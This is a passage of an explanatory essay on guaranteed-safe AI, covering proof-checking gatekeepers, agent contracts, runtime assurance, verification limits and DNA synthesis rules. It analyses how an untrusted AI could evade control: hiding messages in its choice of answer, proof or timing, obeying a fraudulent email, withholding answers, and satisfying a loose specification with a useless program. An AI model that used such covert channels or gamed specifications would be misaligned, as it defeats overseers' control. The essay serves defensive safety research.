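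Ammann's claim that the work deserves serious investment is weaker still. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* also sets an upper limit on the AI she has in mind, which would be too dangerous for people to deal with directly but unable to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. Tegmark and Omohundro set no such limit, and claim that proof would hold "no matter how superintelligent" the AI is.

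Russell, a co-author of the 2024 paper, says in a statement published by Chuck Schumer's US Senate office that developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously" to regulators that their systems meet the required standard. He has also become more outspoken about the companies. In February 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported his warning that the companies were gambling recklessly.

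In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), Russell starts from an acceptable risk of nuclear meltdown of one in ten million per year and reasons that the acceptable risk of human extinction should be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Testing could never show that a system meets this standard. Even if the tests were realistic and independent, showing with 95% confidence that the annual risk was below one in 100 million would take about 300 million years of operation without a catastrophe. But a proof would meet the standard only if the chance of a dangerous error in its world model were also below one in 100 million.

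## Checking what an AI produces instead of the AI itself

One of Hatfield-Dodds's objections to formal guarantees is that the weights of a large neural network are "completely intractable to reason about". Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, largely agrees, as does Omohundro, at least for transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. Neither thinks this damages their case, because they want proofs about the network's outputs. Dalrymple and colleagues take the same view. If the verifier establishes that an output meets the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the AI.

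The idea resembles older proposals for "boxing" a dangerous AI, which mostly involved restricting the channels through which it could act, such as by cutting off its internet access. A gatekeeper can instead leave a channel open, as long as it checks everything that goes through.

### From a task to an accepted answer

Suppose the operator of a power grid has to take 20 lines out of service for repair, one each night, and wants an AI to choose the order. The procedure has four steps:

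1. People write down the task (repair every line once) and the safety specification (no town loses power on any night). They also supply a world model, here a map of the grid with the capacity of each line and the highest demand each town might have.
2. The AI returns an order and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A small program checks every step of the proof.
4. If the proof is valid, the repair crews receive the schedule. Otherwise nothing happens, and the AI can try again.

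There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need 77 years to get through them. A good search method would be much faster, but the checker only has to confirm, without any searching, the AI's calculation for each of the 20 nights that the remaining lines can carry the highest demand. Longer proofs work the same way. If a mathematician has ten possible moves at every step, there are 10³⁰ possible arguments of 30 steps, but a checker looks only at the 30 steps it is given.

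A gatekeeper that only checks proofs can enforce even rules that are too complicated for any program to decide in every case. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) relies on this in its design for AI agents. But as with any rule that demands a proof, the gatekeeper will block some safe plans.

### What people still have to trust

The grid operator could receive a valid certificate and still black out a town. The map might not show that a line failed last week, or the specification might not cover a hospital outside the towns. A bug in the checker could make it accept an invalid proof. The computer that runs the checker could malfunction, or an intruder could send the crews an unchecked schedule.

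The checker is probably easier to make trustworthy than the specification or the world model, because it is short and the operator can run several independently written checkers on the same proof. The other two are usually much larger, and no program can confirm that the specification matches what people want or that the world model matches how the grid behaves.

*Containment Verification* (2026) lists what its design still has to trust after being verified in Dafny, including the rules at the boundary, the definitions that connect the abstract model to the running program, Dafny and its compiler, and a small piece of connecting code. The AI model, its training and its prompts are not on the list. But the design also assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the interface in the abstract model. If the scheduling AI can also send email, the proof about the schedule does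 not cover the emails. Ciliberto and colleagues give a similar warning about confidentiality, that an agent running on another company's servers sends that company whatever it sees, even if every action it takes carries a proof.

Certificates can also make a weak specification look stronger than it is. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes certificates for agent actions, such as deleting a file, that rest on conditions like "the user owns the file", "it is in the permitted folder" and "it is more than 30 days old". The proofs need no extra assumptions, but the paper points out that this does not show the conditions are adequate. A file could meet all three and still be the only copy of somebody's thesis. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) gives the same warning about its own proposal.

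Ciliberto and colleagues propose that the parties record who is responsible for each remaining assumption. A payment company, for example, might be responsible for never charging more than the stated maximum. The record helps settle who pays when an assumption fails but, as they acknowledge, it does not replace evidence that the assumption is true.

### Agents that must prove each action

AI agents, language models that use tools such as email and payment services, are an obvious place for researchers to try gatekeepers. Ciliberto and colleagues offer one of the most complete designs. In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three nights in hotels and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, requires each hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the passport only to the designated consulate. A program called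 the Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee.

Before each use of a tool, the agent must supply a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. The Airlock writes the statement the agent must prove, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one. The statement is that the contract will hold throughout the operation, for every possible state of the things the agent cannot see and every result that the model of the tool allows.

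Suppose the agent has committed €900 to a hotel. It can divide the remaining €1,100 in any way, but it cannot make a €1,200 booking, because the statement it would have to prove is false. In the example, the agent also receives a fraudulent email telling it to send the passport to a different address, and it tries to comply. The Airlock rejects the request because the address is not the consulate's, even though it doesn't recognise the fraud. Later the agent claims its fee before the visa has arrived, and the Airlock rejects that too.

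The Airlock also requires a proof that the model allows at least one result. Otherwise, an agent could get approval for an action that the model didn't cover at all, because a statement about every result the model allows is automatically true if the model allows none. Prices and bookings may also change while the agent works on its proof, so the proof must remain valid through a stated number of the Airlock's own control steps. If the agent takes longer, it has to start again.

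Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every moment, even if the agent is malicious, under assumptions that do not concern the agent. They have also checked the mathematics in Lean. But the travel session is an illustration with simplified proofs, and they leave a practical evaluation to future work, so the paper doesn't show how often an agent would find its proofs in time or how much useful work it would complete. They sensibly suggest that researchers doing such an evaluation report completed tasks alongside violations, because an Airlock that rejected everything would have no violations.

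In other designs, "proof" means something quite different. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a system that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular safety filter ran when an agent generated its response. The system worked on real agents with little delay. However, the filter may still have missed something, and the paper warns against advertising the result as proof of safety.

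In *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026), the agent must express each proposed action in a strict format. An automated solver then checks whether the action can be consistent with a set of safety axioms. If the formula it checks specifies every relevant fact, passing this check is equivalent to proving that the action complies. If the formula leaves some facts unspecified, consistency is a weaker test. For example, a payment with an unknown fee could pass because a low fee would keep it within a €2,000 limit, even though a high fee would break the limit. Ciliberto and colleagues' condition would require a proof that covers both cases.

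*Governable AI* (2025) presents a formal proof that only acceptable commands can pass its enforcement module, whatever the AI outputs. One premise is that a hash function, which condenses a file into a short fingerprint, never gives two files the same fingerprint. No standard hash function meets this condition, because there are more possible files than fingerprints. The protection therefore depends on the AI being unable to find an exception, as with the digital signatures described earlier.

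Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration project because detailed papers and posts did not convince him. These designs are a partial demonstration for narrow rules about what an agent may do. None of them demonstrates a gatekeeper for general AI, and in 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a general-purpose version.

### Always keeping a way back

The repair schedule ends after 20 nights, but an AI that flies an aircraft keeps making decisions throughout the flight, and a proof covering all of them in advance would be very difficult. Ammann therefore proposes requiring only that the AI keep the system where a simpler controller could still bring it to safety.

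Engineers have long used a version of this called the simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that stops aircraft from flying into the ground. A monitor checks for danger while the main controller flies the aircraft. If necessary, a backup controller takes over and performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling it up. In the traditional design, engineers verify the backup controller and the rule for switching to it beforehand, which can be hard for a complicated system.

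*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to verify the backup controller. The system keeps a checked plan in reserve, a sequence of commands that would keep it safe indefinitely from its present state. At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command, and the backup controller proposes a plan that starts with this command and then leads to safety. A decision module checks the whole plan against a model of the system. If the plan passes, the system carries out the first command and keeps the rest as its new reserve. If the plan fails or the check takes too long, the system carries out the next command from the old reserve.

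The safety proof takes only a few lines. The system starts with a safe plan, and at every step it either follows that plan or replaces it with another safe one, so it always has a safe plan. The proof doesn't depend on how either controller works, so both could be faulty neural networks. It does require the decision module and the model to be correct.

In simulations of F-16 fighters, Mehmood and colleagues used neural networks as the backup controller. When the networks alone were responsible for avoiding collisions, two of three aircraft came within 175 feet of each other. With the decision module, the closest distance was 1,602 feet, above the chosen minimum of 1,500. In a harder test, 15 aircraft flew across a circle from evenly spaced points on its edge. Two collided without the module, but with it no two aircraft came closer than 1,500.5 feet.

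The six-inch margin above the limit is less alarming than it sounds, because the standard threshold for a near mid-air collision is 500 feet and the module intervenes only when it has to. But the module predicted the flights of simulated aircraft from the simulation's equations, whereas real aircraft are subject to wind and sensor errors. Mehmood and colleagues allowed for bounded errors in a separate test with seven simulated robots, where the module needed only about two milliseconds to calculate every position the robots might reach.

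This design is also part of Ammann's reply to critics who expect guarantees to cover only short periods. Nobody has to prove what the AI will do next week if its next command leaves the system able to switch safely to the backup plan. But the backup plan must stay safe indefinitely. This is easy for a car that can stop at the roadside and harder for an aircraft. In the earlier water tank example, even stopping the pump would not protect the tank from days of rain.

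Ammann adds that showing a system can recover is easier than specifying safety as a whole. That seems right for aircraft, though somebody still has to decide how far apart they must stay. The design helps much less with irreversible actions, because there may be no safe state to return to once an AI has published a password or released a pathogen.

### Messages hidden in correct answers

A solution can satisfy the specification and still contain a hidden message, a technique called steganography. Suppose the power grid is so robust that the 20 repairs are safe in any order. The AI can then choose among 2.4 × 10¹⁸ acceptable schedules, enough to assign a different one to every possible string of 12 letters. An accomplice who knew the code could read the message from the schedule, but a checker that examines only power supplies won't detect it.

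Ammann proposes requiring a second proof showing that the solution is unique. The AI can then only give that solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information. If *N* answers are acceptable, the AI has *N* + 1 options, including refusal, and can convey up to log₂(*N* + 1) bits.

| What the specification leaves open | Acceptable answers | Most the AI can convey |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 bit |
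| A choice of three suppliers | 3 | 2 bits |
| A choice among 1,023 routes | 1,023 | 10 bits, or two letters |
| The order of 20 repairs | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 61 bits, or 12 letters |
| The last three digits of 1,000 measurements in a design | 10³⁰⁰⁰ | 9,966 bits, or about 2,100 letters |

The last row amounts to roughly a page of text, in digits that no engineer would have reason to examine.

*What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (paulfchristiano, 2010) describes an early version of this defence, in which a long proof is extracted from an untrustworthy "genie" through yes-or-no questions. Asking for the proof bit by bit would take two questions per bit, but paulfchristiano estimated that methods from complexity theory could extract a proof of length one trillion with about 80 questions. For the last question the genie has to return a whole message, so the filter must ensure that the genie can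 find only one message that will pass.

The grid operator could make the schedule unique by asking for the acceptable order that comes first alphabetically. That is trivial if every order is acceptable, but if only some are, the AI has to prove that all the earlier orders fail, which may be far harder than proving that one works. Where uniqueness is too difficult, Ammann would settle for an upper limit on the information in the AI's choice. An engineer might also have a trusted program round off the unimportant digits in a design, but the safety proof would then have to cover the rounded version.

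Even a unique answer may have many proofs, and the AI can hide a message in its choice of proof. The checker should therefore read the proof and then destroy it. Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock instead keeps every accepted proof in a log that both parties can read. This suits two companies that want to audit their agreement, but with a superhuman AI the log would undo the one-bit limit.

A commenter on Ammann's essay pointed out that an AI could also send information by answering some questions faster than others. If an observer can tell in which second of an hour a one-bit answer arrives, that answer can carry nearly 12 bits. The operator can prevent this by releasing every answer on the hour, but power consumption and any tools for inspecting the AI's internal states could also leak information.

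Information also accumulates, so 1,000 unique answers could carry up to 1,000 bits, which matters if the danger is that an AI will manipulate its readers. Another commenter had asked Ammann how anyone could produce a cautious model of human psychology that covers everything a person might do in response to an AI. The commenter who raised the timing problem thought her essay implied an answer. People would assume that a message shorter than some number of bits cannot manipulate anyone, and stop using the AI before its answers total that many. But nobody knows that number, and the same commenter thought 1,000 hostile bits would be more dangerous in a minute than over a year.

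Limiting the AI's choice is still worthwhile, but it does not make the answer harmless. If people ask a question whose only correct answer is dangerous, the AI can give that answer with a valid proof. The AI can also do damage by refusing to answer. For example, it could use its single bit of choice to withhold a repair schedule only on the night before a storm.

### Which tasks have checkable answers

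Ammann favours the approach for power grids and supply chains, but thinks it fits less well where chaotic dynamics dominate or where the result depends on what individual people do, unless their behaviour averages out over a large number of them. A grid operator, for example, may be able to forecast a city's demand for electricity without predicting how much each household will use.

Her other examples of good fits include managing research processes, producing verified hardware, rewriting existing software without bugs, and protecting water supplies and transport systems. A more ambitious suggestion is to combine DNA screening with automated antibody production. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots.

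This is a large concession, because language models do much of their work by writing to people, and a paragraph of advice has no unique correct wording. A gatekeeper could restrict an AI to a fixed set of replies, but then it would no longer be a chatbot in the usual sense. Omohundro is more optimistic and maintains that an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved just as well. That is plausible for designing a bridge, but it is hard to see how a request for help with a condolence letter could be stated as a formal problem.

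Dalrymple and colleagues' examples vary widely in how easy they would be to check. One is translating a program from C to Rust, where the specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one and free of certain security flaws. Another is medical diagnosis, where the specification requires the AI to diagnose diseases precisely and recommend effective treatment. The software specification could become a theorem with some work, but the medical one mostly restates the goal, and it requires a model of the human body and the patient's surroundings.

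People can sometimes make a hard task checkable by narrowing it. Critics have doubted that anyone could prove a DNA synthesis machine harmless, since this seems to require predicting what any sequence would do in a human body. Omohundro replied that he never proposed to predict this automatically. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the gatekeeper would check only whether a requested sequence was on the list. This is much easier to prove, but researchers would have to wait for the board whenever they needed a new sequence.

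Ciliberto and colleagues handle matters of taste by appointing an "expert", for example a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as true under the contract. The travel agent's hotel ratings come from such an expert. This considerably extends the range of tasks that can be checked, but the proof then covers only the recorded rating. A hotel could write its description to impress the expert, and the family could end up in a terrible room even though the certificate is valid.

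The commenter who asked about human psychology also asked whether Ammann would limit dangerous AIs to tasks where people can verify that the answer is correct and unique and, if so, roughly how much economically valuable work that would include. Nobody in the discussion gave an estimate. One would be hard to produce, partly because so many jobs mix tasks that can be verified this way with tasks that can't. A programmer, for example, could deliver code with a proof that it meets its specification, but would first have to talk to the client about what the code should do.

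## The case against guarantees for general-purpose AI

Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels in any software project: properties, which are things that should always or never be true; the specification, which describes what the system does; the implementation, which does it; and reality. Hatfield-Dodds considers the gap between each level and the next a substantial difficulty for every kind of formal method.

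In the earlier lift example, the property might be that the doors never hurt anyone. The specification is that they open only when the car is level with a floor. The implementation is the control program, and the reality might be a 20-year-old lift with a worn sensor. A verifier can prove that the program meets the specification, but not that the sensor still works or that the specification captures the property, since doors can also close on somebody's arm.

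Guaranteed safe (GS) AI adds a world model to cover the motor and the sensor, but Hatfield-Dodds thinks this only moves the problem instead of solving it. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing their worries and asking directly why each would or wouldn't be a problem.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that GS AI at least states them where people can audit them. This is a clear advantage over an AI whose assumptions are buried in its training data, but a smaller one over threat modelling, in which people also write their assumptions down. Compared with threat modelling, a proof adds only the assurance that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. That assurance is useful for a lift, because control programs contain bugs. But for general AI, Hatfield-Dodds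 expects most problems to come from the specification and the world model, and he considers the problems of defining them fatal in practice. As an exercise, he suggests writing both for a biology lab so that they block unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist known for research on altering wild populations.

### Proofs about the network itself

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that anyone could prove much about a large neural network. Even a model considered very small today has a few billion parameters, which he says is far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Each parameter is a floating-point number, stored to a limited number of digits, so the computer rounds after almost every step, and the order of the steps can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, starting with 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing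 the subtraction first gives 1.

A proof about exact numbers would not cover this, or the variation that hardware introduces. The chips that run large models split long sums among many processors and may combine the parts in a different order each time, so the same model can give slightly different results for the same input.

Omohundro does not think this variation prevents formal proof. The number formats have exact definitions, and a verifier can calculate an interval that contains every possible result, then prove that no part of it is unsafe. But the interval may be much too wide. In his earlier example, *x* is between 0 and 1, and simple interval arithmetic gives *x* − *x* a range from −1 (0 − 1) to 1 (1 − 0), although the answer is always 0.

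In a network with many layers, such errors can multiply. Suppose one layer replaces two numbers, *a* and *b*, with their sum and difference, and the next layer recovers *a* and *b* by taking half the sum and half the difference of those results. If *a* and *b* start between −1 and 1, they stay in that range however many times this pair of layers is repeated. But simple interval arithmetic puts the sum and difference between −2 and 2, and then puts the recovered *a* and *b* between −2 and 2 as well. The calculated interval doubles with every pair of layers, so after 100 layers its limits are about a million billion in either direction.

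If the network's final step turns its result into a probability, the verifier can then conclude only that the probability is between 0 and 1. This is a *vacuous guarantee*, true but too weak to be useful. One commenter on *Provably Safe AI: Worldview and Projects* expected this of large language models such as Meta's Llama 3 405B, and noted that the intervals already become huge for tiny models on toy tasks.

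Omohundro answered that there are tighter methods. One is to split the input interval and treat each piece separately. For *x* − *x*, two pieces reduce the limits to −½ and ½, and 1,000 pieces reduce them to −0.001 and 0.001. This works well with one input, but halving the range of every pixel in a small image of 784 pixels would produce about 10²³⁶ cases. Another is to track how the numbers depend on each other, so that the two *x*'s cancel. The other participant replied that tracking every dependence would take exponential time. Omohundro hopes that AI theorem provers will find the true limits by cleverer reasoning.

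### A thousand dollars for one pixel

Hatfield-Dodds offered $1,000 for a proof about a much smaller network, in a comment collected in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies*. The network had to use EfficientNet, a standard image-recognition design, and recognise handwritten digits with at least 99% accuracy. The challenge was to prove, before 2023 and without running the network, how much any of its output probabilities could change if the last binary digit of a single pixel changed. He also offered to bet that nobody would prove anything comparable about a model the size of GPT-3 by 2040.

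One commenter proposed a way to turn each picture into pure black and white before the rest of the network processes it. The computer converts each pixel's brightness, from 0 to 255, to a number between 0 and 1. The first layer would multiply this number by the smallest positive number the 32-bit format can hold. A brightness of 127 or less would then round to exactly 0, and 128 or more would round to that smallest number, which a later step would scale up to 1. Changing the last binary digit of a pixel's brightness can turn 127 into 126, or 128 into 129, but not 127 into 128, so the largest possible change in any probability would be zero.

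Hatfield-Dodds said he would happily pay if this worked, but he did not think it resembled any safety proof that people care about. He's right that the theorem is nearly useless. Still, the proof is short because the commenter designed the network around it, using the same rounding that makes other networks hard to analyse. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a largely mathematical approach to AI alignment, had told Hatfield-Dodds that researchers would probably design systems to make proofs easier, rather than try to prove things about systems designed only for capability. The commenter's network is a small example that supports her view. But the rounding does no harm only because handwritten digits are still legible in black and white, and nobody has shown that a system with the abilities of a modern language model could discard so much detail.

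None of this weakens the case for a gatekeeper, but advocates who give up on verifying the model's weights have to rely on the gatekeeper for almost all of their safety guarantees.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People who doubt that software can be verified often appeal to the theory of computation. The most relevant result, which the mathematician Henry Rice published in 1953, concerns properties that some programs have and others lack, and that depend only on what a program does, not on how it is written. Rice proved that for any such property, no procedure can correctly tell for every program whether the program has it.

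No tool can determine, for every program, whether it will ever send the command "open" to a valve. If such a tool existed, then for any program *P* that sends no commands, we could write a new program that runs *P* and sends "open" if *P* finishes. Applying the tool to the new program would show whether *P* ever finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program.

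The theorem rules out a universal scanner that could correctly determine whether any program written by an AI was safe. It does not rule out a verifier that sometimes returns "don't know", or proofs about programs written to be provable. Omohundro makes this point about the related halting problem: "we don't need to verify general software". Programmers can write only programs they can verify, like the earlier one that stops after 10,000 steps.

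Large networks are hard to verify because checking every input would take too much computation, not because of Rice's theorem. A network that classifies an image performs a fixed number of steps and then stops, so in principle somebody could run it on every possible image. But a black-and-white photograph of 784 pixels has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions. Critics who rely on the theorem are claiming too much. They could more reasonably argue that the gatekeeper will have to reject many useful programs.

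### A general AI with a closed task

Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates use closed domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but general AI to argue that they are important. The two arguments are consistent if one separates the AI from its task. Ammann has in mind AIs that might manipulate people, copy themselves onto other computers or carry out research to improve themselves. These AIs are dangerous because of their general abilities, but the proof is feasible because the task, such as scheduling repairs to a power grid, is closed.

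But the guarantee then covers only the AI's answers to closed tasks. The same AI could negotiate contracts, advise patients and write to voters, and its owner would have strong commercial reasons to let it. Hatfield-Dodds also expects users to turn tools into agents. So his complaint still applies to general-purpose assistants.

He makes a similar complaint about how advocates describe current safety practice. They call it irresponsible and inadequate, but also say GS AI would complement it. Both can be true, since people can add to an inadequate practice, but the descriptions leave it unclear whether a developer who adopted GS AI for a few products would have done enough.

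### Why are there no examples?

Dickson argues that proving a drone could not crash, or that a DNA synthesiser could not make smallpox, would be extremely valuable even if nobody were worried about AI. If such proofs were remotely practical, he writes, several examples would immediately come to mind. He says none exist for any engineered system in the world, and concludes that engineers should be sceptical by default.

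Whether there are examples of guarantees about the physical world depends on what counts as a guarantee. Nobody could prove anything about the physical world without assumptions, so the absence of such a proof isn't evidence of what engineers can or can't achieve. There are candidates if a proof may depend on a model and, as Martinez Suñe pointed out in a comment on Dickson's essay, allow some small risk. Ammann mentions passenger aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles. Dickson also discusses autonomous vehicles and agrees that engineers use formal verification on the vehicles' onboard models, but he doesn't count this as a guarantee because the models only roughly approximate the road.

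The argument also assumes that people would have produced these proofs if they could. Omohundro thinks there has been little demand for them. When nobody is attacking a system, testing works fairly well, and developers can fix software after it fails. Chip makers use formal methods more because mistakes in hardware are expensive. This explanation is plausible for ordinary software but less so for self-driving cars, where lives are at stake and companies have spent heavily.

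Chips are a better test, since their makers have plenty of money, strong incentives and precise specifications. A commenter on Dickson's essay wrote that engineers formally verify smaller parts of a chip but still need randomised simulation to test the larger design. The commenter cited a 2023 paper in which proving that a chip correctly divides numbers in a standard 64-bit format took seven and a half hours of computing. Omohundro replied that the tools rely heavily on brute-force search, and that AI provers should be able to formalise the reasoning engineers already have in their heads. Another participant noted that the proof needs to be run only once. The chip industry is still stronger evidence for Dickson than drones are, because it suggests that size alone can make verification impractical, even when the specification is clear and very little of the outside world is involved.

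Omohundro accepts that the limited use of formal methods is some evidence of big challenges, but he expects AI to change the economics of writing proofs. If it does, past use, which depended on slow, expensive work by human experts, will be a poor guide to future use.

### Safe parts in an unsafe system

Hatfield-Dodds regards safety as a property of a whole system, including the people and institutions around the technology. He recommends the first three chapters of *Engineering a Safer World*, by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. She argues that accidents can happen when every component works as intended, because the danger comes from their interactions.

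The Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999, probably crashed in this way. When its legs unfolded during the descent, the jolt most likely made their sensors signal briefly that the spacecraft had touched down. The software responded as its requirements specified and shut off the engines, about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers knew that the sensors could produce false signals, but the software requirements did not mention them.

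Proving that the software met its requirements would not have saved the lander. A proof covering both the legs and the software might have saved it if the model had included the false signals, because the proof would have failed until somebody dealt with them. Proofs about separate parts can combine into a proof about the whole only if each part is proved to deliver everything the others assume.

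Interactions between systems matter for Ammann's hope of reaching general coverage through many narrow applications. In another comment, Hatfield-Dodds notes that many software bugs come from "feature interactions", a term he credits to the computer scientist Pamela Zave. Suppose Anna's phone blocks calls from Ben, and Carl's phone forwards all his calls to Anna. If Ben calls Carl, Anna's phone may ring, even though both features work as specified. A verified grid controller and a verified electricity-trading system could interfere with each other in a similar way.

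Omohundro agrees that safety is a systems issue but draws the opposite conclusion. Since any unproven part could be a weakness, he wants to model and verify the interactions as well, including social mechanisms such as voting. For Leveson's kind of system, this would mean modelling operators who share passwords, or managers who bypass a gatekeeper because it keeps delaying urgent repairs. Engineers can formalise the rules of a vote, but it is much harder to see how they could formalise the behaviour of everyone who might want to get around those rules.

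Taken too far, the systems view would imply that improving any single component is pointless. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the way people deploy it, and that it is unhelpful to rule out either kind entirely. The same applies to proofs. A proof about the lander's software could have been useful to its designers, provided everyone understood that it did not guarantee a safe landing.

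### Rigour short of proof

Some sceptics want more rigour than testing usually provides but don't demand proof. Hatfield-Dodds favours writing safety properties as code and having a computer search for counterexamples, which is how his testing library works. Any counterexample shows that a property fails, though finding none doesn't prove that it holds. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that people rarely have safety properties precise enough to write in a formal language. He would let a model learn the properties, assume that it has learned them well but imperfectly, and test against what it learned.

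*Heuristic arguments* are closer to proof. They estimate a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated until someone finds a connection. To estimate *x* − *x*, for example, one would first treat the two *x*'s as unrelated and estimate a spread of possible answers, then correct the estimate to 0 after noticing that they are the same number.

The method is attractive for large networks because worst-case bounds are so pessimistic. Suppose a calculation involves a million roundings, each of which moves the result up or down by one unit. A proof has to allow for all of them going the same way, for a total error of a million units. If the directions are random and independent, the total error will typically be around 1,000 units, the square root of a million. The commenter who expected vacuous bounds for Llama thought people would at least have to assume that rounding errors are random in this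 sense. The same commenter believed that an adversary who controlled the order of additions could dangerously influence a current AI. A heuristic estimate would not protect against that attack unless somebody had anticipated it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that has developed this idea, has opened a contest for algorithms that estimate a neural network's behaviour from its weights, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. The warm-up used networks with eight hidden layers. The organisers then increased the number to 32 because their own algorithms work poorly on deep networks. The contest networks are untrained and have random weights. Training creates the kind of connections that a presumption of independence leaves out, so good estimates for random networks may not carry over to trained ones.

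### What the critics concede

Hatfield-Dodds says he turned down co-authorship of the GS AI paper because he found Dalrymple and colleagues uncritically enthusiastic about formal verification and too dismissive of other methods. But he calls formal specification a substantial advance over informal arguments and thinks combining formal and empirical analysis could be very valuable. He has written that being able to state theorems about AGI seems "absolutely necessary for success", though nowhere near sufficient. He also agrees that developers should have appropriately high assurance before they build or deploy an AI that could cause a catastrophe. He expects them to reach that assurance by extending current techniques, using proofs alongside experiments.

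Dickson limits most of his conclusions to the near term. He expects autonomous vehicles to save thousands of lives a year, and thinks formal verification will help by checking the vehicles' approximate models of their surroundings as they drive. He also accepts that a superintelligent AI might make strong proofs about the physical world possible, but argues that these proofs would come too late to protect anyone from earlier threats.

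## Can harm be written down precisely?

A programmer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list of numbers, along with a proof that it works. Her specification requires only that each number in the result be at least as large as the one before it. The AI supplies a program that always returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so the program meets the specification and the proof is valid.

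She adds that the result must be as long as the input, but given 3, 1, 2, a program could still pass by returning 0, 0, 0. She then adds that every number in the result must come from the input, but the program could still return 1, 1, 1. She needs to require that each number appear in the result exactly as often as it does in the input, so that only 1, 2, 3 will pass.

The difference between what she first wrote and what she meant is the *specification gap*. Her first specification was too loose because it allowed results she didn't want. A specification can also be too strict. If she had required each number to be larger than the one before it, no program could have met that requirement for a list that contained the same number twice.

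*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a correct formalisation as one that is neither too loose nor too strict. A computer can sometimes check whether two formulas mean the same thing, but it can't check whether a formula matches what the user meant, because only the user knows that. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates checking that the specified properties are desirable from verifying that a system has them.

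Sorting is an easy case, since everyone agrees on what a sorted list is. People agree much less about what counts as harm.

### Three rules for a DNA synthesiser

Much of the argument about DNA synthesis machines, which build DNA to order, is about which specification they should meet. The argument began with the bioterrorism example in Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper, where they required designs to be "provably safe for humans" and synthesis machines to have "a proof of safety".

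Hatfield-Dodds took this to mean proving that the DNA itself is harmless to humans, and said it would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dickson read the proposal much the same way, and argued that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect someone requires simulating the virus and the whole body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of this kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

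Whether a DNA sequence is harmless depends partly on how people use it, so even unlimited computing power could not settle the question from the sequence alone. The gene for insulin, for example, encodes a drug that keeps people with diabetes alive but can kill them in an overdose. The specification would have to cover doses, patients and perhaps intentions.

Under Omohundro's approved list, a biosafety board makes that judgement. The machine would only check for the board's digital signature, so the proof has to model the machine, including its electronics and tamper sensors, but not the human body. This answers the objection about simulating bodies, at least for synthesis machines. But Hatfield-Dodds's reading was reasonable, given what the 2023 paper required of the design software.

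An approved list is only as reliable as the board's judgement, and a customer might join several approved pieces into something the board would have refused. The list would also slow research. A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ by one letter and about 4.5 million that differ by two, and biologists often order many variants to see what each change does. The board could approve whole families of variants by a general rule, but it would need to know that the rule allows nothing dangerous.

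A list of forbidden sequences would interfere less with research but would miss new threats. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that current list-based screening will likely fail over time to detect AI-generated biological agents.

Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a third rule, that a virus must be unable to enter a human cell. A verifier would pair each protein the virus can make with each protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether that pair could let the virus in. If a virus had 10 proteins and human cells had 3,000 kinds of surface protein, there would be 30,000 pairs to check. Each check would cover only a tiny patch of the cell's surface, which is far less work than simulating a body. However, some viruses, such as herpes simplex, enter cells by using several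 proteins together, and checking pairs in isolation could miss that.

The three rules give different verdicts on the same orders:

| Sequence ordered | Harmless to humans | On the approved list | Cannot enter a human cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new virus that infects people | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| A venom protein that paralyses muscles from outside the cells | Rejected | Rejected unless the board lists it | Accepted |
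| A virus that kills wheat | Unclear, since it could cause a famine | Rejected unless the board lists it | Accepted |
| A modified virus that carries a gene therapy | Unclear, since it has benefits and risks | Accepted once the board lists it | Rejected |
| A new variant of a harmless enzyme | Accepted, if anyone can prove it | Rejected until the board lists it | Accepted |

Ammann acknowledges that her rule would exclude some helpful gene therapies. It would also miss one of Dickson's examples, in which somebody uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a human cell, so the sequence doesn't need to enter the cell by itself.

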